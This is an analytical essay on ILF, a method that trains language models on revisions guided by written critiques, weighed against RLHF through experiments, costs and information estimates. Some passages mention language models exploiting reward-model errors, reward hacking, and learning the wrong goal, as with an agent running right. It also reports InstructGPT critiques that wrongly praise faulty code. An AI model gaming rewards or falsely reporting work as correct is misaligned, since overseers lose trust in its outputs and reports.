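# Jon Ander Campos's case for natural-language feedback as an alternative to RLHF

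## What is the argument, and what is Campos's part in it?

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and it picks up the text's errors, insults and buggy code along with its fluency. Developers therefore add a later stage of training in which people judge what the model writes, usually by choosing the better of two outputs. Jon Ander Campos, a natural language processing researcher with a doctorate from the University of the Basque Country, belongs to a group of eight who argued in 2022 and 2023 that such a choice reveals little about what people want, and that a written critique of a single output reveals more. They built a training method on that idea, called Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). A person criticises an output in plain words, and a language model uses the critique to write several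 revisions. The model that wrote the original output is then trained on the revision that best addresses the critique.

### From comparisons to a trained model

ILF is an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT. Campos Tejedor's doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Feedback in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (2023), describes RLHF in three steps and traces it to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues.

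The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After many such picks, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict them. It gives every answer a score, and the gap between two scores translates into a probability. With the usual formula, equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers either answer, a gap of one point means 73%, and a gap of two points means 88%. In the last step the language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to read these new answers, which is the great convenience of the method. It is also a danger, because the reward model is only an approximation and the language model can drift towards text that exploits its mistakes. The quantity that the algorithm maximises therefore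 includes a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. The term π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The more training has raised an answer's probability, the larger the logarithm and the more it reduces the reward. The constant β scales this reduction.

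Supervised fine-tuning is simpler than RLHF. Developers collect prompts with finished answers, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of those answers. A person or a machine has to produce a good answer first, whereas in RLHF people only have to recognise the better of two. ILF ends in supervised fine-tuning, with the revised outputs as the finished answers, and uses no reinforcement learning.

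### From "correct" and "incorrect" to written critiques

Campos's earlier research used a signal that carried no more information than the comparison. In *Improving Conversational Question Answering Systems after Deployment using Feedback-Weighted Learning* (2020), Campos, Cho and colleagues wanted a question-answering system to keep learning after its release. Users generally cannot supply the right answer to their own questions. At best, they can mark a reply as correct or incorrect.

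The team's algorithm, feedback-weighted learning, samples several of the system's answers to each question and trains the system on them with unequal weights. An answer marked "correct" gets so much more weight that any answer marked "incorrect" in the same sample counts for almost nothing. Answers to which the system gave a low probability also get more weight, to compensate for being sampled less often. A small share of the answers, 3% in the final setting, is random so that the system keeps exploring to some extent.

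The team simulated user feedback by marking a reply correct if it matched the dataset's answer exactly. On QuAC, a collection of dialogues about people with Wikipedia articles, the system's score for word overlap with the right answer rose from 49.0 to 53.1 out of 100. Continued training on the right answers gave 55.1. The gain was larger on questions about cooking, a subject missing from the system's original training. There the score rose from 39.8 to 49.7, compared with 50.6 from training on the right answers. Right-or-wrong feedback can evidently produce most of the gain that comes from training on the right answers, when that feedback is always accurate.

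Users sometimes misjudge answers, and for his thesis Campos measured how often. Annotators read a conversation and judged the system's last answer without seeing the source passage, as a real user would. They rejected about 21% of the correct answers and accepted about 25% of the wrong ones. When he added errors at those rates to the simulation, the QuAC score fell from 49.0 to 2.8. A new version of the algorithm, which gave less weight to answers on which users disagreed, reached only 3.9. Campos reports this as a negative result. He assigned the errors at random, though, and points out that real users would err more on hard questions than on easy ones, so the drop may overstate the problem.

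Kyunghyun Cho, a co-author of the 2020 paper, hosted Campos on visits to New York University, where Campos met his later co-authors on language feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts, using 100 critiques that the researchers wrote themselves. For the much larger sequel, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), they hired annotators to write critiques of 5,000 summaries. Campos is the second author of both papers, after Jérémy Scheurer. He is fourth of eight authors on *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), which applied the method to computer programs, and third on *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), a journal version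 that combined the work on summaries and code. By then he had an email address at Cohere, a company that develops language models. Scheurer and Angelica Chen are the lead authors of this work, so "Campos's case" is shorthand for a case he made jointly with them and others.

The fullest prose statement of the case is a 2023 forum post, *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*. The post lists Campos as a co-author on the two 2023 papers, and Korbak, another co-author, lists the post on his forum profile. Its phrasing doesn't show how Campos himself would put the case, except where it describes language feedback as more natural and information-rich than comparisons, a form that "conveys more bits of information". Almost the same sentence appears in section 2.2.3 of the thesis, of which Campos is the sole named author.

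That section is short, and the thesis as a whole is about something else. Campos lists the papers on language feedback among work outside the thesis, and in the introduction he calls binary feedback the fastest and easiest kind for people to give. The points he adds under his own name are mostly cautions. He notes that free-form feedback is a less direct training signal than a demonstration of the right answer, and that systems trained on such feedback alone have done worse. In the final chapter he writes "we believe that natural language feedback provides more information than human comparisons", but adds that nobody has formally analysed the advantages and disadvantages of the two. He also says that asking ordinary users for critiques is unrealistic and that buying them from trained annotators is expensive.

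### How many bits are in a comparison?

The information argument dates from the first paper, in which Scheurer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a comparison conveys limited information "per human evaluation" and that a critique conveys more. The claim is about a single evaluation and doesn't cover how long it takes or how much it costs.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison of two outputs has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. It carries less when the outcome is predictable, such as when one output is gibberish, or when the person judging may be wrong.

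How much less? Scheurer and colleagues checked a selection of their comparisons in 2023 and found that the annotators' choices matched the authors' own 81% of the time. Purely as an illustration, take the authors' choice as the true preference and suppose that either output was equally likely to be the better one. The information in a label is then

1 − H(0.81), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

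H(0.81) is about 0.70 bits, which leaves 0.30 bits. The annotators agreed with one another 70% of the time, close to the 69% expected if each is right 81% of the time and they err independently. User verdicts in Campos's study carry similarly little information. With error rates of 21% and 25%, a "correct" or "incorrect" mark carries about 0.22 bits if right and wrong answers are equally common.

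At 0.3 bits each, the 5,000 comparisons in the 2023 dataset hold at most 1,500 bits, or less than 200 bytes. Comparing that total with the number of letters in 5,000 written critiques is not enough to settle which kind of feedback is more informative.

Counting letters is the wrong way to measure how much a critique reveals about a person's preferences, because most of the information in a sentence concerns its wording. Two annotators who both think that a summary leaves out the main event will write different sentences, and the difference reveals nothing about what either of them prefers. A long critique can even be empty. The group also tried critiques written by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, and *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* reports that these often restated the task or offered only praise. The ILF papers do not measure how far a critique reduces uncertainty about the person's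 preferences, which is the quantity that matters.

The information in a critique can be roughly estimated from the 2023 study, whose annotators had to name the most important shortcoming of each summary. It could concern coverage, accuracy, coherence or something else. If a critique only identified one of those four categories, with all four equally likely and the choice always right, it would carry two bits, more than six times the 0.3 bits of a noisy comparison. Some choices would be wrong, since people who disagree in 30% of cases about which summary is better will presumably disagree about the worst flaw too. But a real critique also carries extra information because it identifies which fact is missing or wrong. Some of this detail applies to only one Reddit post, so it adds less to a general picture of what makes a good summary.

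So the direction of the claim is plausible, but its size is unknown. Chen and colleagues only "conjecture" in the journal version that critiques give expressive and targeted information about a model's failings. Abadal, Dhuliawala and colleagues, a separate group, likewise "posit" in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) that text lets users give richer feedback than comparisons do. They reported that their method reduced toxic output more than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most common in RLHF, even when simple rules generated the feedback. Rule-generated text holds no more human opinion than the rules do, so the result supports text as a training format but is little evidence of how much a human critic can convey.

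### Why did the winner win?

A second argument is that a comparison label leaves out the person's reason for preferring one output to another. *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* gives the example of an agent whose run through an environment was preferred to another. The label does not show whether the person preferred that run because the agent reached the goal or because it ran to the right.

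Suppose the goal has been on the right in every comparison so far. Then "reach the goal" and "run right" always predict the same winner, and ten thousand more comparisons of the same sort will not distinguish them. Each label can provide a full bit of information about which run was better without indicating why. One comparison with the goal on the left would distinguish the two rules, if somebody thought to collect it, and so would one sentence telling the agent to head for the goal. This argument is stronger than the one about bits because it depends only on whether a critique contains the information the labels lack, not on how much it contains overall.

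The same thing happens with text. If the more accurate of two summaries is usually also the longer one, a reward model can learn to reward length. Campos later worked on this problem within RLHF. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee et al., 2025), on which he is fifth of six authors, starts from the observation that reward models quickly overfit to superficial features of their training data. The researchers had language models write critiques of the outputs and gave these to the reward model as additional input, which improved its performance and reduced the amount of human annotation it needed. This suggests that written reasons can help a system that still learns from comparisons.

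The forum post originally conflated two ways training can go wrong, and was corrected after a reader's comment. Goal misspecification means that the training signal rewards the wrong thing, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment. Goal misgeneralization means that the signal was right throughout training, but the model learned a different goal that also fit the data, as with the agent that runs to the right. This is a failure of inner alignment. The reply to the comment concedes that the works cited in the post concern misgeneralization.

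This distinction matters for ILF because a critique states the reason, but only the model that writes the revision receives the critique. The final model trains only on the prompt and the revised output. In the example, it would train on a run that reaches the goal, on the right, and could again learn to run right. A revised output contains much more information than a one-bit label, and it may differ from the original in exactly the way the critic cared about. But the final training data leaves out the critic's reason, so the ambiguity argument supports written critiques in general better than it supports this way of training on them.

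The post also argues that people have spent thousands of years adapting language to help them cooperate, so its words already mark out the concepts they care about. It concludes that, because language models have trained on those words, feedback in language should generalise in ways that people expect. The premise is reasonable, but the ILF experiments did not test the conclusion separately, and only the largest models in the group's trials could make much use of critiques. One of Campos's later papers also complicates the conclusion. In *No Need for Explanations*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), with Campos as third author, placed incorrect answers to mathematics problems in a model's prompt, with and without an explanation of the mistake. The models did better without the explanations, which appeared to constrain them too tightly. However, these worked problems had factually correct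 answers, and the models were not learning anyone's preferences from them.

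## How does training on written critiques work, and what did the experiments find?

### From a faulty program to a training example

In the journal version, Chen and colleagues illustrate ILF with a small programming task. The model has to write a Python function, `sum_every_other`, that adds up every other element of a list, starting with the first. Its first attempt returns `sum(lst)`, which adds up every element. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, this program returns 10 instead of 4 (1 + 3). It fails its unit tests, short automatic checks of a program's results.

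A person reads the program and writes that it sums every element "instead of every other one", and that it should first slice the list in steps of two. A second model, the refinement model, receives the task, the faulty program and the critique, and writes several new versions, called refinements. One of them returns `sum(lst[::2])`, which sums every second element, and passes the tests. The original model then trains on the task description paired with that program, because users of the finished model will supply only a task.

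The critique is useful because the original model may never find a good answer alone. In the code experiments, it had failed all 30 attempts at every training task, so it had no correct programs to train on. The refinement model, given a critique, also made 30 attempts at each task and solved 61% of the tasks at least once. For each of those tasks, the researchers picked one passing program at random.

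Summaries can't be checked with unit tests, so choosing the best refinement is harder. In 2022 Scheurer and colleagues generated 20 refinements of each summary and kept the one closest in meaning to the critique, as measured by a model that turns texts into lists of numbers. This method makes sense if the critique describes the ideal summary. On the more varied critiques of 2023, it did no better than picking at random, so the group asked InstructGPT whether each of five refinements incorporated the feedback. They scored each refinement by the probability InstructGPT gave to "Yes", averaged over five wordings of the question.

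### Why train on the best refinement?

The mathematical case for ILF starts from an ideal model that writes good outputs more often than bad ones:

π\*(x₁) ∝ exp(βR(x₁, t))

Here t is the task, x₁ an output and R its reward, a measure of quality. The constant β sets how strongly the ideal model favours quality. If a program earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, then at β = 0 both kinds are equally likely, and at β = 5 any passing program is about 148 times as likely as any failing one. (In the RLHF formula a larger β gave the reward less influence. Here it gives the reward more.)

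Training should bring the real model, π, as close as possible to π\*. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over all possible outputs:

KL(π\*, π) = Σ π\*(x₁) log π\*(x₁) − Σ π\*(x₁) log π(x₁|t)

The first sum does not contain π, so training cannot change it. Training can only shrink the divergence by increasing the second sum, which means raising the model's log-probability for each output in proportion to how often the ideal model would write it. This is the same as supervised fine-tuning on outputs drawn from the ideal model.

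The ideal model, π\*, isn't available to sample from, so ILF uses a standard workaround called importance sampling. It draws outputs from another source, q, and weights each one by π\*(x₁)/q(x₁). If q produces an output twice as often as the ideal model would, that output gets a weight of one half. Here, q is the whole process of writing a first attempt, getting a critique and refining the attempt. The critiques' only role in the mathematics is to make q a better source of good outputs.

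One of the journal's reviewers objected that these weights cannot be computed. To find q(x₁) for a single refinement, one would have to add up the probabilities of every first attempt and every critique that could have led to it, and nobody can calculate the probability that a person writes a particular critique. The reviewer found the mathematics interesting but "not very related to the method". The authors answered in *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses* that they had deleted part of the derivation by mistake. The restored part treats q as constant, on the grounds that human feedback is consistently good and the refinements should therefore be about equally good. The weights then depend only on the rewards:

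wᵢ = exp(βRᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βRⱼ)

If three refinements have rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their weights at β = 10 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At β = 100, the best one gets more than 99.99% of the weight. As β grows without limit, the best refinement's weight approaches 100%, and the objective becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on one refinement per task.

The reason given for treating q as constant is weak, since refinements can be equally good without being equally likely. But the last step of the derivation works without that assumption. As β grows, differences in exp(βR) outweigh any fixed differences in q, so a single best refinement ends up with all the weight. The assumption matters only when several refinements tie for best, as passing programs do. The derivation therefore supports training on the best refinement, but it would equally support training on the best output from any other source,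 so experiments have to show whether critiques are a good source.

Later work suggests that leaving out the weights does little harm. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one model for both the first attempt and the revision, so they could compute the weights. Training was more stable, and the final results were better, without them. The weight of a long text is a product of one ratio per token (a word or piece of a word), so small differences multiply into extreme values. The researchers also tested ILF's recipe of training only on good revisions, which did worse than variants that also learn from bad ones. Those variants compare each revision's reward with the average for first attempts and make the revision less likely if its reward is lower.

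### Summaries: 100 critiques, then 5,000

Before the first summarisation test, Scheurer and colleagues checked whether models could follow a critique. They asked GPT-3 models of several sizes to delete up to three named offensive words from a sentence. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the next largest, which had about 6.7 billion.

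They then wrote critiques of 100 summaries by InstructGPT and fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on the selected refinements. On 100 new Reddit posts, the fine-tuned model's summaries had a win rate of 51.0% against the Reddit users' own. (The win rate is the share of cases in which evaluators preferred the model's summary, with a tie counting as half.) GPT-3 without this training scored 19.0%, InstructGPT 35.0%, and GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries 44.0%. The standard error on the two highest figures was 5 points, so the gap between them could be due to chance. The authors also judged the summaries themselves.

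The 2023 study was much more careful. Besides the 5,000 critiques, its annotators wrote an ideal summary of each post, and independent evaluators ranked summaries of 698 new posts. The group ran two such evaluations, which compared partly different sets of methods. The win rates below are against the annotators' ideal summaries.

| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 22.5% | not included |
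| GPT-3 fine-tuned on unrevised summaries | 27.3% | not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 trained with ILF | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| InstructGPT with best-of-64 sampling | highest | 45.1% |
| ILF with best-of-64 sampling | not included | 50.8% |

Scheurer and colleagues write that ILF outperformed fine-tuning on human summaries, and in the first evaluation it was ahead with 100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples. But the lead with 5,000 examples was 2.4 points, and it shrank to 0.6 when evaluators ranked the same summaries again alongside different competitors. Since the standard errors are a little under 2 points, it is safer to say that ILF did about as well as fine-tuning on human summaries, which is still a good result for a method that needs only critiques from people.

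Best-of-64 sampling did better than ILF. InstructGPT wrote 64 summaries of each post and a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons chose one, while ILF had only one attempt per post. The group did not run RLHF itself but used best-of-64 sampling, which is often competitive with it, as a stand-in. When the ILF-trained model also wrote 64 summaries for the reward model to choose from, its win rate against the human summaries rose to 50.8%, or about even. The group concludes that critiques and comparisons teach a model different things. The 5.7-point gain over best-of-64 alone supports that, although the two methods also started from different models.

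The drop from 51.0% in 2022 to 31.3% in 2023 reflects a comparison with stronger human summaries, not a decline. Evaluators preferred the new human summaries to the Reddit users' own 72% of the time, so a model exactly level with the Reddit users would win only 28% of the time against the new ones.

Stronger comparison summaries don't fully explain the change in results, because they should lower every score without changing the order. In 2022, ILF was ahead of both fine-tuning on unrevised summaries and InstructGPT. With 100 critiques in 2023, its win rate was 19.6%, the same as fine-tuning on unrevised summaries and slightly below InstructGPT's 20.8%. In the journal version, Chen and colleagues list possible causes: the 2022 critiques had to state how to improve the summary, the authors wrote them and judged the results, and the prompts and selection method were different. No experiment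 separated these causes. The larger test did not support the 2022 claim that 100 critiques are enough for roughly human-level summaries.

### How much of the gain came from the critiques?

Scheurer and colleagues also had evaluators compare the refinements directly with the first summaries. When InstructGPT was told to improve a summary but received no critique, evaluators preferred the new version 59.4% of the time. They preferred it 63.9% of the time when the model also received a critique, and 69.1% when the best of five such refinements was selected. About half of the total gain over 50% therefore required no human input. The critique added 4.5 points and selection another 5.2, though selection also relies on the critique. Critiques had mattered more in 2022, when refinements made without them did no better than the first summaries (50.3%).

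The critiques affected what the refinements changed. InstructGPT addressed the critique's main point 30.8% of the time when it hadn't seen the critique and 49.6% of the time when it had. The selected refinements did so 57.4% of the time.

These figures describe the training data, not the trained model. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on refinements written without critiques would show how much of ILF's final win rate depended on the human critics, but the summarisation results don't include that experiment.

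Some of the improvement may come from length. Picking the longest refinement beat a random pick 65.0% of the time, compared with 56.0% for InstructGPT's selection and 63.3% for a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons. When a reviewer pointed this out, the authors replied that human raters commonly prefer longer text even when the content is the same, and that they did not want to rely on a spurious shortcut. That is a good reason not to select by length, but it also casts doubt on the other results, because the same kind of rater produced all the win rates. The annotators' ideal summaries averaged 41 tokens, compared with 29 for InstructGPT's first summaries. About 77% of the critiques concerned coverage, and a summary usually gets longer when it has to include a missing fact.

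That 77% also lowers the earlier estimate of how much information a critique conveys. Accuracy accounted for 16% of critiques, coherence for 5% and other matters for 2%. With shares this uneven, naming the category conveys about one bit on average, compared with two if all four categories were equally common.

The group tried once to keep the critique in the final training data. They trained GPT-3 to write a critique of a given summary and then a refinement. This model's win rate was 26.1%, compared with 36.0% for ordinary ILF in the same evaluation. The researchers suspect that the combined task was too hard for the model or needed more data. Song and colleagues had more success in 2026 with a model that learned to predict critiques as a side task, which suggests that training a model to produce critiques can work.

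### Repairing programs

For the code experiments, Chen and colleagues used CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, and a set of 974 beginner-level Python problems. The model failed to write a correct program for about a third of them. For each of these, annotators chose a faulty program that looked easy to fix, wrote a critique and then repaired the program with as few edits as possible. CodeGen-Mono was poor at using critiques at first, so the researchers trained a copy of it on 44 of the human repairs. This refinement model then produced correct programs for 78 other problems, and the researchers trained the final model on only those 78 programs.

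The table gives results on 100 test problems. Pass@1 is the estimated chance that a single program passes all its tests, and pass@10 is the estimated chance that at least one of ten programs does.

| Training data for CodeGen-Mono | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference programs from the dataset | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| ILF, refinements by the trained copy | 36% | 68% |
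| ILF, refinements by GPT-3.5 | 34% | 68% |
| ILF, refinements by GPT-4 | 32% | 65% |
| Critiques and repairs by InstructGPT (one example in the prompt) | 19% | 55% |
| Critiques and repairs by InstructGPT (two examples in the prompt) | 25% | 59% |

ILF improved pass@1 by ten points over the untrained model. The journal abstract compares ILF's 36% with the 22% reached by training on the reference programs, which makes the gain look larger because that training had lowered the model's score. The comparison with training on human repairs is more informative, and there, as with summaries, ILF roughly matched the human-written answers. It scored between one point lower and three points higher, depending on the refinement model, but those differences mean little with only 100 test problems.

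The authors suggest that correct reference programs did harm because they were too unlike what CodeGen-Mono would write itself. More of them contained code to which the model assigned very low probability, whereas a refinement is usually the model's own program with a small correction. They explain the InstructGPT result similarly. InstructGPT often wrote a new solution instead of correcting the faulty program, so CodeGen-Mono had to learn a different approach from scratch. If they are right, part of ILF's advantage comes from staying close to the model's own work rather than from the information in the critique. The summarisation study does not fit this explanation neatly, because Scheurer and colleagues found that ILF changed GPT-3 more than training on human summaries did, although they had expected it to change the model less.

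InstructGPT's critiques were worse than the human ones. In a sample of 50 from each source, the human critiques addressed 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. InstructGPT wrongly reported that nothing needed fixing in 14% of cases, and one of its critiques of a faulty program read, in full, "Great job!" Using InstructGPT on up to 200 problems did not close the gap to ILF. But InstructGPT wrote both the critiques and the repairs in this test, and its repairs were often correct even when its critiques were not. The low scores therefore don't show what would happen if a model wrote only the critiques.

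Before any training, Chen and colleagues ran a better test of whether the words of a critique matter. They gave CodeGen-Mono either the right critique for a faulty program or one written for a different program. Pass@10 was 13.8% with the right critique and 4.0% with the wrong one. A reviewer said an irrelevant critique might simply distract the model, and asked for a comparison with no critique. Chen and colleagues said they would have liked to include one but had prioritized other experiments.

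### What the tests left out

The experiments used GPT-3 (2020) and CodeGen (2022), which are now several generations old, and tested only short outputs, namely summaries of at most 48 tokens and functions of a few lines. A later paper, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to write 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the critic. This shows that written feedback can be applied to longer texts, but it does not test ILF on them because the method also uses numerical scores and a reward model.

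In the code experiments, the more bugs a critique covered, the less often the refinement model's corrected programs passed their tests. This weakness matters for longer outputs, which usually have more than one fault. The authors suggest giving the model one correction at a time.

ILF is meant to run in rounds, with new critiques of the improved model's outputs each time, but the researchers tried this only on summaries, with 100 critiques per round. After three rounds, the model was no better than one trained on 300 refinements from the first round alone (a 50.9% win rate). When they started again from GPT-3 and trained it on the pooled refinements from all three rounds, the resulting model beat the same baseline 55.6% of the time. They attribute this to a model forgetting some of what it learned earlier when it is trained round after round. The evidence for this is thin, because pooling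 gave no benefit with two rounds.

The experiments also did not test what happens when the critic is wrong. In the code study, the authors checked the critiques by hand and dropped the incorrect ones, and the unit tests would have caught most bad repairs anyway. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are mistaken. In ILF for summaries, the selection step could make this worse, because it scores refinements on whether they incorporate the feedback, not on whether the feedback was right. A refinement that added a critic's factual error would score well and go into the training data.

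## Are written critiques cheaper, more informative and safer than comparisons?

### Three minutes against one

Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that annotators in the summarisation study took an average of 61.5 seconds to choose between two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a critique and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. A critique took about three times as long as a comparison, and only 13 seconds less than writing a summary. ILF relies on criticising a text being easier than writing one, which was barely true for texts this short.

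The measurements probably understate the difference. The instructions listed the comparison first, then the critique, then the ideal summary, so annotators had already worked out what was missing from a model's summary before they wrote their own. The researchers also left out any time over seven minutes, which probably reduced the measured times for the writing tasks more than for the comparisons.

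Still, the earlier results look different once annotation time is counted. The group gave ILF 5,000 critiques and the reward model 5,000 comparisons. At these speeds, the critiques would take about 250 hours and the comparisons about 85. Annotators could make nearly 15,000 comparisons in 250 hours, and 5,000 were already enough for best-of-64 sampling to beat ILF.

If a comparison carries roughly 0.3 bits and naming the type of flaw carries roughly one bit, comparisons yield about 0.29 bits a minute and critiques about 0.33, which is nearly equal. Any substantial advantage per minute has to come from the detail in a critique, such as which fact is missing, and nobody has measured how much that detail helps.

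Code was far more expensive. Annotators received $23 for the average annotation, which took 27 minutes and included both a critique and a repair. Chen and colleagues give no separate time for the critique and only assume that describing a fault is often less work than fixing it. The refinement model received critiques for 128 problems and solved 78 of them, so the other 50 critiques added nothing to the final training data. Including the 44 annotations used to train the refinement model, 78 short programs required 172 annotations, or about $4,000. ILF itself would cost less because it does not need human repairs for the 128 problems.

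### Does ILF save human effort?

One of the journal's reviewers objected that the code results show no improvement in "human feedback bandwidth", meaning the gain from a given amount of human input. The data support this objection. ILF scored three points higher than training on human repairs alone, but it used 172 critiques and 44 repairs, while the simpler method used 78 repairs.

The authors replied in *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses* that a capable refinement model needs no training on human repairs. They pointed to added tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote refinements after seeing only two examples. This answers part of the objection. With such a model, ILF needs critiques instead of the repairs that the simpler method needs. The two methods score about the same, so ILF saves effort only if a critique takes much less time to write than a repair. GPT-4 might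 also have solved many of these beginner-level problems without any critique, and the group did not test that.

Another reviewer had expected the authors to say that ILF needs less data than RLHF. The authors answered that early RLHF projects used tens of thousands of comparisons, while ILF used fewer than 100 examples for code and about 5,000 for summaries. They added that each comparison may be easier and cheaper to collect, but speculated that ILF's total cost could still be lower because a comparison cannot specify where and how an output should change. They suggested testing this by counting how many comparisons equal one critique, using the same raters, models and data, but did not have the resources to do so.

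*Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* acknowledges that comparisons are "much easier" to collect than good critiques and that the ILF papers do not demonstrate higher sample efficiency. Marking a single answer right or wrong, which Campos Tejedor called the fastest and easiest kind of feedback, takes even less work than comparing answers. Abadal and colleagues found some evidence that text can make training more efficient, matching PPO's performance on summarisation with 20% of the samples. But the number of samples doesn't measure how many hours people worked.

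RLHF has another economic advantage, because a trained reward model can score any number of new outputs, whereas ILF needs a new critique for every output it revises. But developers who change their model or their standards may have to pay for new comparisons too. A reward model trained on the ILF group's own 5,000 comparisons predicted annotators' choices correctly 73.4% of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model on 90,000 comparisons from an earlier study, also of Reddit summaries, its accuracy on the same test was only 68.6%, because those comparisons came from different raters and different summaries.

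### One critique for 40 comparisons?

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, the closest thing to the missing experiment, Ye and colleagues estimated that one high-quality critique is worth roughly 40 ordinary comparisons.

The researchers started with 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each with a human label for the better one. A language model wrote a short critique of each answer without access to the other answer or the label, and the reward model received the critique along with the answer. The main test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs covering ordinary chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. The researchers also supplied critiques for the test answers.

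The figure of 40 appears to come from dividing 200,000 by 5,000. With critiques by GPT-4-Turbo, 5,000 pairs produced a better reward model than 200,000 pairs without critiques. The ratio was lower with weaker critics. With critiques by Cohere's Command R+, 5,000 pairs were as useful as about 90,000 without critiques, a ratio of 18. With critiques by the smaller Command R, they were as useful as about 62,000, a ratio of 12. Each pair had two critiques, one per answer, so the ratio for a single critique is lower still.

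This is not the exchange rate that Campos and his co-authors wanted, because no person wrote the critiques and each one supplemented a human comparison instead of replacing it. A GPT-4-Turbo critique also includes a judgment of the answer, which the reward model can simply learn to follow. Ye and colleagues checked for this by having Command R+ score the answers out of ten itself. Its scores ranked only 7% of the reasoning pairs correctly, compared with 81% for a reward model that used its critiques. Guessing would get 50%, so the 7% suggests that Command R+ often gave both answers the same score, which the test counted as an error. The researchers did not repeat the check with GPT-4-Turbo, whose critiques produced the figure of 40.

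The benefit also depended on which model the reward model was trained from. The table shows the share of pairs judged correctly after training on 5,000 pairs, with and without GPT-4-Turbo's critiques. The base model had no earlier training on preferences, while Command R, a later version of the same model, had already learned from many. PandaLM is a separate test set.

| Test set | Base model, no critiques | Base model, critiques | Command R, no critiques | Command R, critiques |
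|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 25% | 38% | 39% | 38% |
| Trick questions | 69% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Safety | 60% | 69% | 75% | 74% |
| Reasoning | 72% | 85% | 90% | 87% |
| PandaLM | 37% | 51% | 63% | 51% |

Critiques helped the base model on all five tests but lowered Command R's accuracy on four of them, and critiques from two of the weaker critics lowered it on all five. Ye and colleagues describe this as "limited improvement", which understates the decline. They suggest that a model with so much preference training has less to gain. The larger experiments are consistent with this, since reward models trained on 200,000 pairs performed about equally well with and without Command R+'s critiques. Critiques seem most valuable when comparisons are scarce.

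The researchers did not train a language model with these reward models, so it is unknown whether the gains would carry over to a chatbot's answers. Using the reward models would also require generating a critique for every answer they score.

### When an explanation adds nothing

*No Need for Explanations*, the study of mistakes in mathematics prompts, is evidence against the value of written reasons. Alazraki and colleagues, who first released it as *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, gave seven models prompts containing eight worked problems. One version showed only correct solutions, another showed a wrong solution before each correct one, and a third also included an explanation of each mistake, written by GPT-4. The models then had to solve new problems, correct wrong solutions, or judge whether a solution or a single step was right. The problems came from four datasets,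 ranging from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics.

The models did better without the explanations in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points for solving problems, 2.2 for correcting solutions and 6.2 for judging them. However, the models usually did better with prompts that included both wrong and correct solutions than with prompts that included only correct ones, even when the researchers added six more correct examples to make the lengths equal.

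One of the paper's examples shows why an explanation can be redundant. A box holds four bags of 20 cookies, and each cookie has 20 calories. The wrong solution calculates 400 calories per bag, then divides by four. The correct one counts 80 cookies and gets 1,600 calories. The explanation is that the calories per bag should be multiplied by the number of bags, but anyone who compares the two solutions can see that. The models could apparently infer such reasons too. Human raters scored the models' explanations of their own verdicts at 0.98 out of 2 when the prompt contained no explanations, and 1.01 when it did.

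The case for critiques still holds despite this result, because ILF uses them to help a model produce a good answer when nobody has written one yet, whereas the mathematics prompts already contained the correct solution.

If anything, the result supports leaving the critique out of the final training data, as ILF does. It also suggests that leaving out the faulty first attempt, as ILF also does, may be a mistake. But the experiment used only prompts, and a model might respond differently if it were fine-tuned on the same material. Alazraki and colleagues leave that question to future work.

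### Does ILF supervise the process?

The safety case is more theoretical. The ILF group never trained a model with RLHF, so its experiments could not show which method produces the safer model.

One of its claims is that ILF is process-based. Process-based training judges the steps a model takes to reach an answer, while outcome-based training judges only the result. A model trained only on results may find unintended ways to get them. In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues describe ILF's training signal as process-based and cite earlier work in which such signals reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The reasoning in *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback* is that critiques lead to the revised outputs on which the model trains, and so guide what it learns at each step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its weights.

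But those are steps of the training algorithm, whereas process supervision concerns the model's own steps, such as the lines of a proof. If guiding gradient descent were enough to make a method process-based, all supervised fine-tuning on finished answers would qualify, and the label would not distinguish ILF from training on human summaries.

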